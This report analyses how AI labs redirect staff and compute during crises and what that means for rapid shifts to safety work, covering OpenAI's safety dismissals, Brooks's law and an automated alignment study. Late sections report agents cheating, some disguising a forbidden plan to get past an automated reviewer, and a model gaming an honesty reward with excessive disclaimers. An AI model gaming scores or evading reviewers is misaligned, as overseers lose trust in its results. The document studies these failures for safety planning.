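The drawback is also the same, because an assessor may find it harder to delay a model that her own boss has to deliver. OpenAI had already closed three other teams with related purposes since 2024. The timing also looked bad, because OpenAI made the reported change within days of disclosing the most serious incident in its history. But the reorganization was already under way on 12 July, so it can't have been a reaction to that disclosure, and the end of the preparedness team was quite possibly part of the same plan.

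The August pause is some evidence that the assessments still influenced decisions at OpenAI after the reported break-up. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity, and its leadership delayed work on the next flagship as a result.

### Three dismissals in the autumn

OpenAI lost three other members of its safety staff within weeks. The dismissal of researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October. They then published an open letter to the board and several of the company's safety committees, calling on OpenAI to let in the outside safety monitors it had promised and to preserve people's ability to follow how advanced models reason.

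OpenAI and the three employees it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job and that the company gave him no details. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three said OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

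OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

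Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. A company trying to tighten its security has good reason to enforce its rules on confidential information, and OpenAI's staff had complained for years that those rules were too loose. But an outside investigation is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the investigators. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought was their job.

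The two sides agree more about the research itself. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian article based on AFP's reporting, quotes an internal note in which an OpenAI research manager fully agreed with the letter's recommendations on following models' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on AI safety soon afterwards. The letter called the dismissals terrifying for those who remained. If other researchers feel the same way, the effect on safety work could be much larger than the loss of three people.

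### Employees' warnings

Some OpenAI employees had asked for more security months before the incident. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two of these employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and OpenAI added no security measures.

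The Times saw the emails with the warnings, so this part of the account doesn't depend on the employees' memories. OpenAI's own post of 18 August supports their main point. The company acknowledged that, before the incident, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools. Anthropic's security team could put its work ahead of other projects in April, while the two OpenAI employees with a similar worry could only write to executives who were trying to meet a release date.

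Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the release of ChatGPT, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Three said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the environments in which researchers test new models. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

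OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invested heavily in protecting itself. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. Reuters' sources may not be typical of the staff, but the company has since made several of the changes the sources wanted.

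Employees also put pressure on Anthropic. Many of them, and some of its senior leaders, signed a letter in the summer asking AI companies to coordinate more on the pace of development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October and criticized its attitude to risk. Two resignations are few for companies of this size, but each removed a researcher who cared about the problem.

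In early November, after Reuters asked for comment on the employees' warnings, OpenAI announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement. OpenAI will work with Cathedral Systems, the startup that said it had broken into Anthropic a few days earlier, and will pay outsiders up to $172,000 for exceptional discoveries of flaws. The word "next" suggests that OpenAI also thinks of its earlier security work as a temporary sprint. If so, some of the production engineers who moved in August may already have gone back.

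## How fast each company moved, and what moved

Google declared its code red no more than 21 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it needed another 27 months to build a model that led the field. In 2025 OpenAI declared a code red 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 and had a leading model 10 days later. The roughly 80-fold difference in catch-up time is not a fair measure of speed, because OpenAI had nearly finished its model before the code red, while Google had to merge two laboratories and train several generations of Gemini.

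The dates for leading models come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI produces by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A company sets a record when it releases a model that scores higher than every earlier one. This is harder than matching the best rival, so the last column of the table somewhat overstates how long it took to catch up.

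| Case | Rival's release to order | Order to first transfers | Order to first product | Order to first record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code red, December 2022 | At most 21 days | At most 21 days | 90 to 111 days (Bard) | 825 to 846 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Google's merger, April 2023 | 141 days | Not known | 230 days (Gemini 1.0) | 705 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta's generative AI group, February 2023 | 89 days | Not known | 141 days (Llama 2) | No record |
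| Meta's DeepSeek war rooms, January 2025 | At most 7 days | At most 7 days | Not known | No record |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | No single release | Not known | 282 days (Muse Spark) | No record by 1 September 2026 |
| Meta's transfers to Applied AI, March 2026 | No single release | At most 39 days to the first compulsory ones | Not known | No record by 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's code red, December 2025 | 13 days | Not known | 10 days (GPT-5.2) | 10 days (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
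| OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 | No rival involved | Not known | About 5 months (a research paper) | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's security effort, April 2026 | No rival involved | Not known | Not known | Does not apply |
| OpenAI's security work, July 2026 | No rival involved | 11 to 41 days after it disclosed the incident | Not known | Does not apply |

Google's figures are ranges because its order came on an unknown day between 30 November and 21 December 2022. The merger followed on 20 April 2023, at most 141 days after the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025, 825 to 846 days after the order. OpenAI's 13 days run from 18 November to 1 December.

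The column on first transfers matters most for judging how fast companies redirected researchers, but six of its ten entries are unknown. The figures for Google's code red and Meta's war rooms are upper limits taken from the dates of press reports. Managers had assigned people by those dates, but the figures don't show how many had started the new work.

The first interval also leaves out threats that build gradually. ChatGPT and Gemini 3 each had a release date that executives could react to, whereas Google fell behind in coding over several months. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan that by the time a company notices such a gap, "a number of months have passed", and the effort to catch up then becomes political. The engineer dated the mistake to the summer of 2025. In April 2026, eight to ten months later, Sergey Brin told staff to move faster. The delay in 2022 was at most three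 weeks.

### Who has led on Epoch's index

In its edition of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.63 points and OpenAI's o1, the previous record holder, 142.67. The margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so Google may have taken the lead a little later.

Google could also have set its first record earlier. In September 2024 a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.69, but twelve days before, OpenAI had released o1-mini, which scored 136.64. OpenAI's model was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Without it, Google would have set its first record after about 21 months instead of 27.

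An older edition by Epoch AI goes back to December 2021, when it puts two Google models, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's own GLaM, at the top. Neither was released. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, but they fit the view that in 2022 Google lacked products more than research. So Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's first record since GPT-4, was probably not its first ever.

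No Meta model had set a record by 1 September 2026, but the gap between Meta's best models and the record has changed a lot.

| Meta model | Release | Score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.57 | 126.19 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.56 | 127.61 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 128.97 | 130.00 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.03 | 144.63 | 11.6 |
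| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.56 | 158.55 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.16 | 162.48 | 7.3 |

The generative AI group that Meta formed from existing staff in 2023 closed nearly all of the gap within a year of releasing Llama 2. It then lost nearly all of that ground with Llama 4, after other companies had turned to reasoning models. The expensive new laboratory that Meta opened in 2025 regained about half of it with Muse Spark. Meta's scores rose by 22 points between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark 1.2, but most of that rise only kept it from falling further behind, because the record rose by 18 points in the same period. Muse Spark 1.2 was about as good as GPT-5.2 Pro, which was eight months older.

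These gaps are approximate because Epoch AI's scores shift as it adds results. Its June 2026 edition put Muse Spark only 3.3 points behind the record. The choice of index matters even more. On 12 October 2026, 469 days after Zuckerberg announced Superintelligence Labs, Meta released two stronger models, presented in its *Muse Wonder* (2026). The better one came second on Artificial Analysis's index with 56 points, two behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Artificial Analysis then changed its set of tests. In Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Meta's better model and Claude Opus 5.5 are eight points apart. Whether Meta had caught up by October 2026 depends on which version of the index one uses.

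### What moved first

Companies seem to change priorities and reassign product engineers fastest, within days or weeks. Compute comes next, then reporting lines, and research programmes take longest. The evidence for this order is uneven, and several cases don't fit it.

Google's code red fits the pattern best. Managers reassigned teams within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, the company changed its reporting lines after 141 days by merging Google Brain and DeepMind, and it took more than two years to produce a leading model. But compute did not move before reporting lines, because pooling the two labs' chips was a main reason for merging them. Work on Gemini may also have begun before the merger.

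At Meta, reporting lines often changed faster than anything else. In the 84 days from 27 May to 19 August 2025, Meta gave its AI teams three different structures. No laboratory could plan, train and release a large model in that time, so Meta changed the structures before anyone could find out whether they worked.

OpenAI's code red changed priorities first, which fits the predicted order. The company had begun shifting compute towards language models months earlier by refusing successive requests for compute. Some people quoted by The Irish Times also described a reorganization of teams around ChatGPT, but they did not say when it happened, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the changes in compute.

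Superalignment is the clearest exception. OpenAI announced the team and its leaders in a single day but never delivered anything like the promised compute. In July 2026, OpenAI immediately took compute away from its researchers when it stopped running advanced models that could execute code. The production engineers did not move to security until August.

These two cases differ because OpenAI was giving out compute in one and withdrawing it in the other. Managers can switch off a training run the same afternoon. To give the chips to new work, they need somebody with an experiment ready to run, and they usually have to turn down another team that wants them. Compute is therefore among the first things to move when a company wants to stop something, but moves much later when it wants to build up a new line of research.

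Individual researchers can also move much faster than research programmes. Yuandong Tian was helping with Llama 4 less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which is about as quickly as any product engineer moved in these cases. But a new model based on what Meta had learned from DeepSeek would have taken many more months.

How quickly researchers can switch projects probably depends on how similar the projects are. A person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions told the Financial Times that the company was treating language models as "an engineering problem" of scaling up compute, algorithms and data. If that is right, many of OpenAI's researchers use the same tools and can switch between language model projects quickly. Shared tools would not help someone moving from video generation to language models, or from language models to an alignment question that nobody yet knows how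 to test.

### Why it is hard to say what caused what

OpenAI's code red seems to have made little difference to when it regained the lead. On Epoch's index, OpenAI set records on 10 June, 7 August, 7 October and 11 December 2025, at intervals of 58, 61 and 65 days. GPT-5.2 Pro, the December model, arrived almost exactly when one would have expected it without a code red. OpenAI also said that it had been building GPT-5.2 for many months.

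The next three intervals were shorter, at 56, 28 and 49 days. This is weak evidence that the code red taught the company to work faster, because six intervals are too few to separate a change of pace from luck. The order also concerned ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personality more than the general ability that Epoch measures.

It is also uncertain how clearly OpenAI regained the lead. Epoch's September 2026 edition puts the ordinary GPT-5.2 at 153.31, just above Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06, but the older edition put GPT-5.2 about two points below Gemini. Only GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, scored clearly higher, and even its range overlaps with Gemini's.

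Companies also declare emergencies when they are doing badly, which makes the emergencies look more effective than they are. A laboratory's results depend partly on luck, such as whether a large training run goes well, so an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one whatever the managers do. Another DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something is underperforming at Google, the usual solution is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". If so, Google reorganizes when it could expect some improvement anyway.

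Leads have also become short. The Decoder reports that the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI planned its code red to last eight weeks, so a rival's model would often have lost its lead before the code red ended, whatever OpenAI did. Google's recovery in October 2026 was equally brief. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index with 59 points until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it within weeks with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That quick loss weakens the case for crediting the August reshuffle with Google's lead.

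The best comparison would be a similar company that fell behind and gave no order. Anthropic comes closest, since it is not publicly known to have declared a code red over a rival's model. In July 2023 its Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and less than eight months later Claude 3 Opus was very slightly ahead. Google declared a code red and took far longer to catch up. This shows little more than that a laboratory can catch up without a public emergency, because Anthropic may have had emergencies that never leaked and, unlike Google, it had no search business to protect and no second laboratory to merge with.

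Anthropic began transferring product engineers in April 2026 and set a record on Epoch's index on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. The record does not show that the transfers disrupted nothing, because the engineers came from product teams and most of the work on the model had probably happened before they moved. Any disruption is more likely to have affected the features that those teams postponed.

### Brooks's law

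Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, he called the rule an "outrageous oversimplification" but thought it captured a general truth.

One reason is that newcomers need time to learn the work, and teaching them slows the people already doing it. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives another: the benefit of dividing work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. Alexandr Wang made the same point when he argued for smaller teams at Meta.

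Whether extra people speed up an eight-week emergency project depends on how long they take to learn the work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten engineers have 80 person-weeks of work left, and their company sends them five more people. While the newcomers are learning, they finish nothing and each takes up half of a colleague's time, so the team works at the pace of 7.5 people. If learning takes four weeks, the team completes 30 person-weeks in that time. Fifteen people then finish the other 50 in 3.3 weeks, and the project ends less than a week early. If learning takes six weeks, the project takes 8.3 weeks, so the extra people delay it. The break-even point is a little over five weeks, and would be lower if the example included the time spent coordinating a larger team.

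The evidence for Brooks' law is weaker than its fame suggests. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) reports that Brooks still defended the law twenty years later as the best first approximation. It also cites a British study in which about half the managers of projects that had badly overrun their schedule or budget tried to rescue them by adding staff. This finding shows that the remedy is common, but not how well it works.

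*An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, by the software estimation company QSM, compares large software projects in the company's records. Projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff helped somewhat on smaller projects, up to about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, extra staff mainly hurt quality and raised costs. But the paper compares team sizes, and a project that starts with 50 people differs from one that starts with 20 and adds 30 in a crisis. Neither QSM nor McConnell measures how productive people are after a transfer within a company, which would be the most useful evidence here.

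The AI cases fit the law where the work was hard to divide and already far along. Tian and his colleagues joined Llama 4 too late to change its main decisions. Meta may have been right in 2025 to prefer a small team for its next models.

The law applies much less to Anthropic's security effort and Meta's transfers to Applied AI. Those tasks needed little ramp-up or coordination, so adding people should work roughly as managers hope, at least until the tasks run out.

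Bard fits QSM's findings better than Brooks's. Google released it quickly, with help from several departments, but its quality suffered. However, Google had also shortened its reviews and chosen a small model, and either decision could explain Bard's faults even if the extra people had no effect.

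## What the cases imply for moving researchers to safety work

Several plans for the arrival of very powerful AI depend on a developer shifting much of its effort from capabilities to safety within months. No company has announced moving a large group of capabilities researchers to alignment, so the code reds and transfers of 2022 to 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether a company could make such a shift that quickly.

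### The proposals

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible responses to misaligned AI by how much political will each needs. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C depends on one leading company, which uses its lead of two to nine months to work against misalignment and then hands over to AI quickly and perhaps messily. In Plan D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute.

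Plan C is the closest to a code red for safety. A company that uses its lead for safety has to find other work for the people who were making its next model more capable, and the obvious step is to move many of them to safety work. Plan D is closer to what OpenAI's Superalignment team became.

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma. Magma should scale up its capabilities aggressively and "spend most safety resources on preparation" until AI makes its software research about three times faster. It might change course only after that point. One possible goal is to build an AI researcher at least as trustworthy and capable as the people it replaces, which could then finish the safety work. Under this plan, most capabilities researchers would keep their current jobs until late, and any switch would come just when research was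 moving fastest.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, also expects AI to do much of the work. In *The Checklist* (2024), he set out what a developer like Anthropic would have to achieve for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He thought that if adequate safeguards were ready in time, it would probably be because of "a surge of AI-accelerated safety R&D" shortly before.

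The best-known fictional version is in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In its "slowdown" ending, a company called OpenBrain shuts down its most advanced model and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes AI systems doing all the coding and most of the thinking, work that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. People don't fully trust the AI systems, so they read the experiment reports, argue with each other and try to find a safe way forward.

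Kokotajlo's team has since published a scenario of what it thinks should happen instead. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a decade for solving alignment cautiously. A few months of ramp-up would hardly matter with that much time, but could use up most of the lead in Plan C.

Critics of these plans have mostly worried about time. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* objects that Google's safety plan works only if there is enough time to find mitigations after stronger capabilities appear. In a reply to *The Checklist*, a critic asked for a clearer account of how the emergency would end, and for a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. A company that waits for an emergency before moving its researchers is also relying on having enough time.

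### What carries over from a code red

Leaders can reorder a company's priorities in days. Altman did so with a single memo in December 2025, but he was defending a product. Anthropic's security effort of April 2026 is a better test for safety work because no rival or launch was involved, and its security team could still put the work ahead of other projects, including research. Anthropic has since described putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict as "pacing" within a company. It distinguishes this from pacing across the industry, which needs governments and competitors to cooperate. A company can pace its own work alone, as Anthropic did for about three months.

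Safety work also uses many of the skills and tools of capabilities research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI agents looked for ways to train common faults out of models, provides direct evidence of this. The agents relied mostly on techniques that post-training researchers already know. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those they proposed against power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

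The freeze on Anthropic's training environments showed the same overlap among people, because the environments' owners could start looking for reward hacks immediately. They were also working on an important cause of misaligned behavior, since Anthropic has found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to it.

The overlap is smaller elsewhere. An engineer who keeps a pretraining run going on thousands of chips has no advantage in judging whether a model that passes its honesty tests is honest. In 2023 OpenAI tried to recruit machine learning researchers with no background in alignment to its Superalignment team, but the team stayed too small to show how well such researchers do in large numbers.

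### Where the comparison breaks down

Teams reassigned in a commercial code red have a product to ship. Those that Google reassigned in 2022 were working towards a developer conference in May, and everyone could see whether Bard was out. Safety work often has no comparable launch, so Anthropic gave each team exit criteria in the spring, and most teams had met them by early summer. The lack of a product therefore matters little for security work, where managers can list the accounts to close and the connections to block. It matters more for alignment, where a goal like Superalignment's can be years away.

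Success is also harder to measure in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where even experts may disagree about what a good result is. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful once deployed, but they can't safely let a dangerous model try. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. The paper argues that human judgment on such questions is often systematically wrong.

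Similarly, researchers at Anthropic wrote on the company's Alignment Science blog that the field is unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know that it does if it succeeds.

Google ended its 2019 code yellow while the weakness in searches continued, because the exit criteria measured other things. A safety emergency could end the same way, with models that pass the chosen tests but still have the fault that caused the alarm. The risk is greater for safety because developers train models on scores, and a model can learn to raise its score without the fault being fixed. Mythos Preview, for example, had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

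Safety research is also short of people who can direct newcomers. Superalignment had only about 25 members when it closed, and Anthropic's investigation of its models' behavior in the July incidents had little work for a large group of newcomers.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that started from an idea written by an experienced researcher. People had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks for both groups, which is a large part of a research director's job. The result suggests that newcomers need less guidance once somebody has turned a worry into a measurable problem.

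The last difference, and perhaps the hardest to plan around, is that a commercial code red prioritizes work that supports the company's income, while a safety emergency puts the projects that bring in money on hold. OpenAI resumed work on advertising before its code red was due to end, and it repeatedly prioritized other work over Superalignment's requests for compute.

Commercial interests don't always prevail, as Anthropic and OpenAI both held back commercially valuable work in 2026. But both companies faced threats to their business as well as to the public. Stolen model weights would be a commercial disaster, and so would an agent that broke into a customer's systems. Companies have no such commercial reason to work on aligning a model that doesn't exist yet.

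The pressure would be worst in a close race. A model typically keeps first place on Epoch's index for about seven weeks. A company's lead in research may be longer than its lead in released models, but seven weeks is less than the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. A company might therefore have to start moving researchers knowing that a rival would probably overtake it before the work was done.

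### A worked example

An invented example shows the importance of ramp-up time. A laboratory moves 250 researchers to a safety group of 60. For four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and the original 60 spend half their time training them. After that, everyone is fully productive.

If the transfer lasts eight weeks, the 250 newcomers each do four weeks of useful work, or 1,000 researcher-weeks in total. Training them takes 120 researcher-weeks from the safety group (half of 60 people's time for four weeks). The net gain is 880 researcher-weeks, or 44 percent of the 2,000 implied by the announcement (250 people for eight weeks). If the transfer lasts 26 weeks, the net gain is 5,380 of a nominal 6,500, or 83 percent.

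Now suppose that ramp-up takes eight weeks instead of four, and nothing else changes.

| Length of transfer | Nominal researcher-weeks | Net gain with four weeks' ramp-up | Net gain with eight weeks' ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 2,000 | 880 (44%) | −240 |
| 12 weeks | 3,000 | 1,880 (63%) | 760 (25%) |
| 26 weeks | 6,500 | 5,380 (83%) | 4,260 (66%) |

In an emergency as long as OpenAI's code red, a transfer with the slower ramp-up loses the safety group more work than it gains, because the group spends two months teaching people who then return to their old jobs. An eight-week transfer breaks even if the ramp-up takes just over seven weeks. Over half a year, the company gets most of the work it hoped for at either ramp-up speed.

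Four weeks is probably realistic for someone repairing training environments but optimistic for someone new to alignment. The example's assumption about teaching is also optimistic. Sixty people teaching half-time equal 30 full-time teachers, or about one for every eight newcomers. In the earlier illustration of Brooks's law, each newcomer took up half of a colleague's time. At that rate, 250 newcomers would need 125 full-time teachers, about twice the size of the whole safety group.

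The example also assumes that the laboratory has enough good experiments and chips for 310 people. If it doesn't, some newcomers will be idle however quickly they learn. But the example leaves out any benefit from slowing capabilities work, which may be part of the reason for the transfer.

### When AI agents do the research

An AI agent needs much less ramp-up time than a person. Once a company has an agent that can do a piece of research, it can start another copy within minutes if it has the chips. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that by early 2027 the company's systems could fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. If that happens, compute may be the most useful thing to move to safety work in an emergency.

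Chen and colleagues tested agents on alignment problems that already have clear scores. They built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code.

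A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 60 to 80 percent on a benchmark, for instance, closes half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each fault entirely hidden from them.

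For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The hidden tests matter because the agents had spent days trying to raise the visible scores.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

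The comparison favors the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and with that many noisy measurements, some will look good by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also note that researchers at the leading laboratories might have done better with more time and resources. The study does show that agents can cheaply produce many promising methods for people to refine.

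In another experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This experiment is closer to what a company would need in an emergency, and it took only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of computing can replace an alignment team.

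The team detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), though the true rate may be higher. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from a detected case. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring itself.

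The study's main limitation is that it covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. It also didn't test whether the improvements would last through a long period of RL on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the harder problems, where they expect agents to make mistakes that people won't notice. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

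A weak case for safety can look very strong if its tests share a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose a company runs five tests, each with a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If agents designed all five around the same wrong assumption, the chance could be close to one in ten.

People's work would therefore shift to deciding what to measure, building the tests and looking for errors that the agents share. Capabilities researchers might be quite good at some of this because they have seen many models exploit badly designed scores. They would be less prepared to judge whether a whole body of evidence shows that a model is safe.

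Bowman and one of his critics also disagree about how far companies will let agents take over. In *The Checklist*, Bowman expected that developers would not trust models to change their infrastructure freely, so engineers' time would remain scarce. In the long reply to him, the critic predicted that companies would find this restriction unacceptable and said they should plan how to use AI in those areas. Engineers who can be moved quickly will still be valuable if Bowman is right, but if his critic is right, the scarce people will be those who can check the agents' work.

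Compute is likely to become scarcer as the problems get harder. In the main experiment, each agent tried about 30 methods in two days. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, the same 30 attempts would take one agent three months. A company in a hurry would have to run them in parallel, which takes more chips. Chen and colleagues fear that slow feedback could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

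If a company paused a large training run and had experiments ready, AI agents could start using the chips much sooner than 250 newly transferred people could.

### Preparations

The cases support several preparations that a company could make before an emergency:

- **Named roles.** The company can decide in advance who would move, who would direct them and what each person would do first. Google did some of this when it named leads in its code yellow of 2019. Short rotations would help even more, because someone who has already spent a month on safety work needs little ramp-up later. The researchers who rotated to safeguards and security at Anthropic in 2026 may now be such a reserve.
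- **Exit criteria.** These should measure the fault that caused the emergency and include tests that nobody used in training. The company should also decide what happens if a team can't meet them, since otherwise a deadline or a rival's release is likely to end the emergency.
- **Reserved compute.** OpenAI's promise to Superalignment had a percentage but no schedule. A better promise would give the amount for each quarter, cover the chips that run AI agents as well as those for training, and name the person who can release them to other teams.
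- **Outside checks.** Somebody who doesn't report to the executives in charge of the next model should be able to see whether the staff and chips moved, and whether the exit criteria were met.

Named roles are of little use if nobody can fill them. Google and Meta moved responsible-AI staff into the organizations that build their models, and OpenAI closed several safety teams. Spreading specialists across a company may help with the next release, but in an emergency the company would need enough of them together to train newcomers. It should also ask for volunteers early, because a researcher who doubts the purpose of a safety project can leave for a competitor. Meta drafted thousands of engineers into new work within weeks, but many hated it.

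Publishing goals can help hold people to a plan. Anthropic calls its roadmap a "forcing function" for work that crosses reporting lines. But in May 2026 it moved the target for the first phase of its long-term security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it had put the resources into more immediate security improvements. That may have been the right decision, and outsiders could at least see the new date and the reason for it, while they had no comparable way to follow Superalignment's compute.

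Security work is also better done early. The reply to *The Checklist* argued that a developer needs protection against the most capable governments by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research, and that building it in a hurry would be very costly. In the spring, Anthropic needed a company-wide effort to harden its defenses. If a company puts off security work until its models are dangerous, security and alignment will compete for the same managers and engineers.

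A board of directors may not be enough of an outside check. The same reply expressed doubt that Anthropic's board would act independently unless its members had well-developed views of their own on AI safety, because they would otherwise probably defer to the company's leaders. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its July incidents, which is useful but comes after the event. To check a transfer while it is under way, evaluators would need access agreed in advance, including written rules on what employees may tell them. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagree about that kind of communication with METR.
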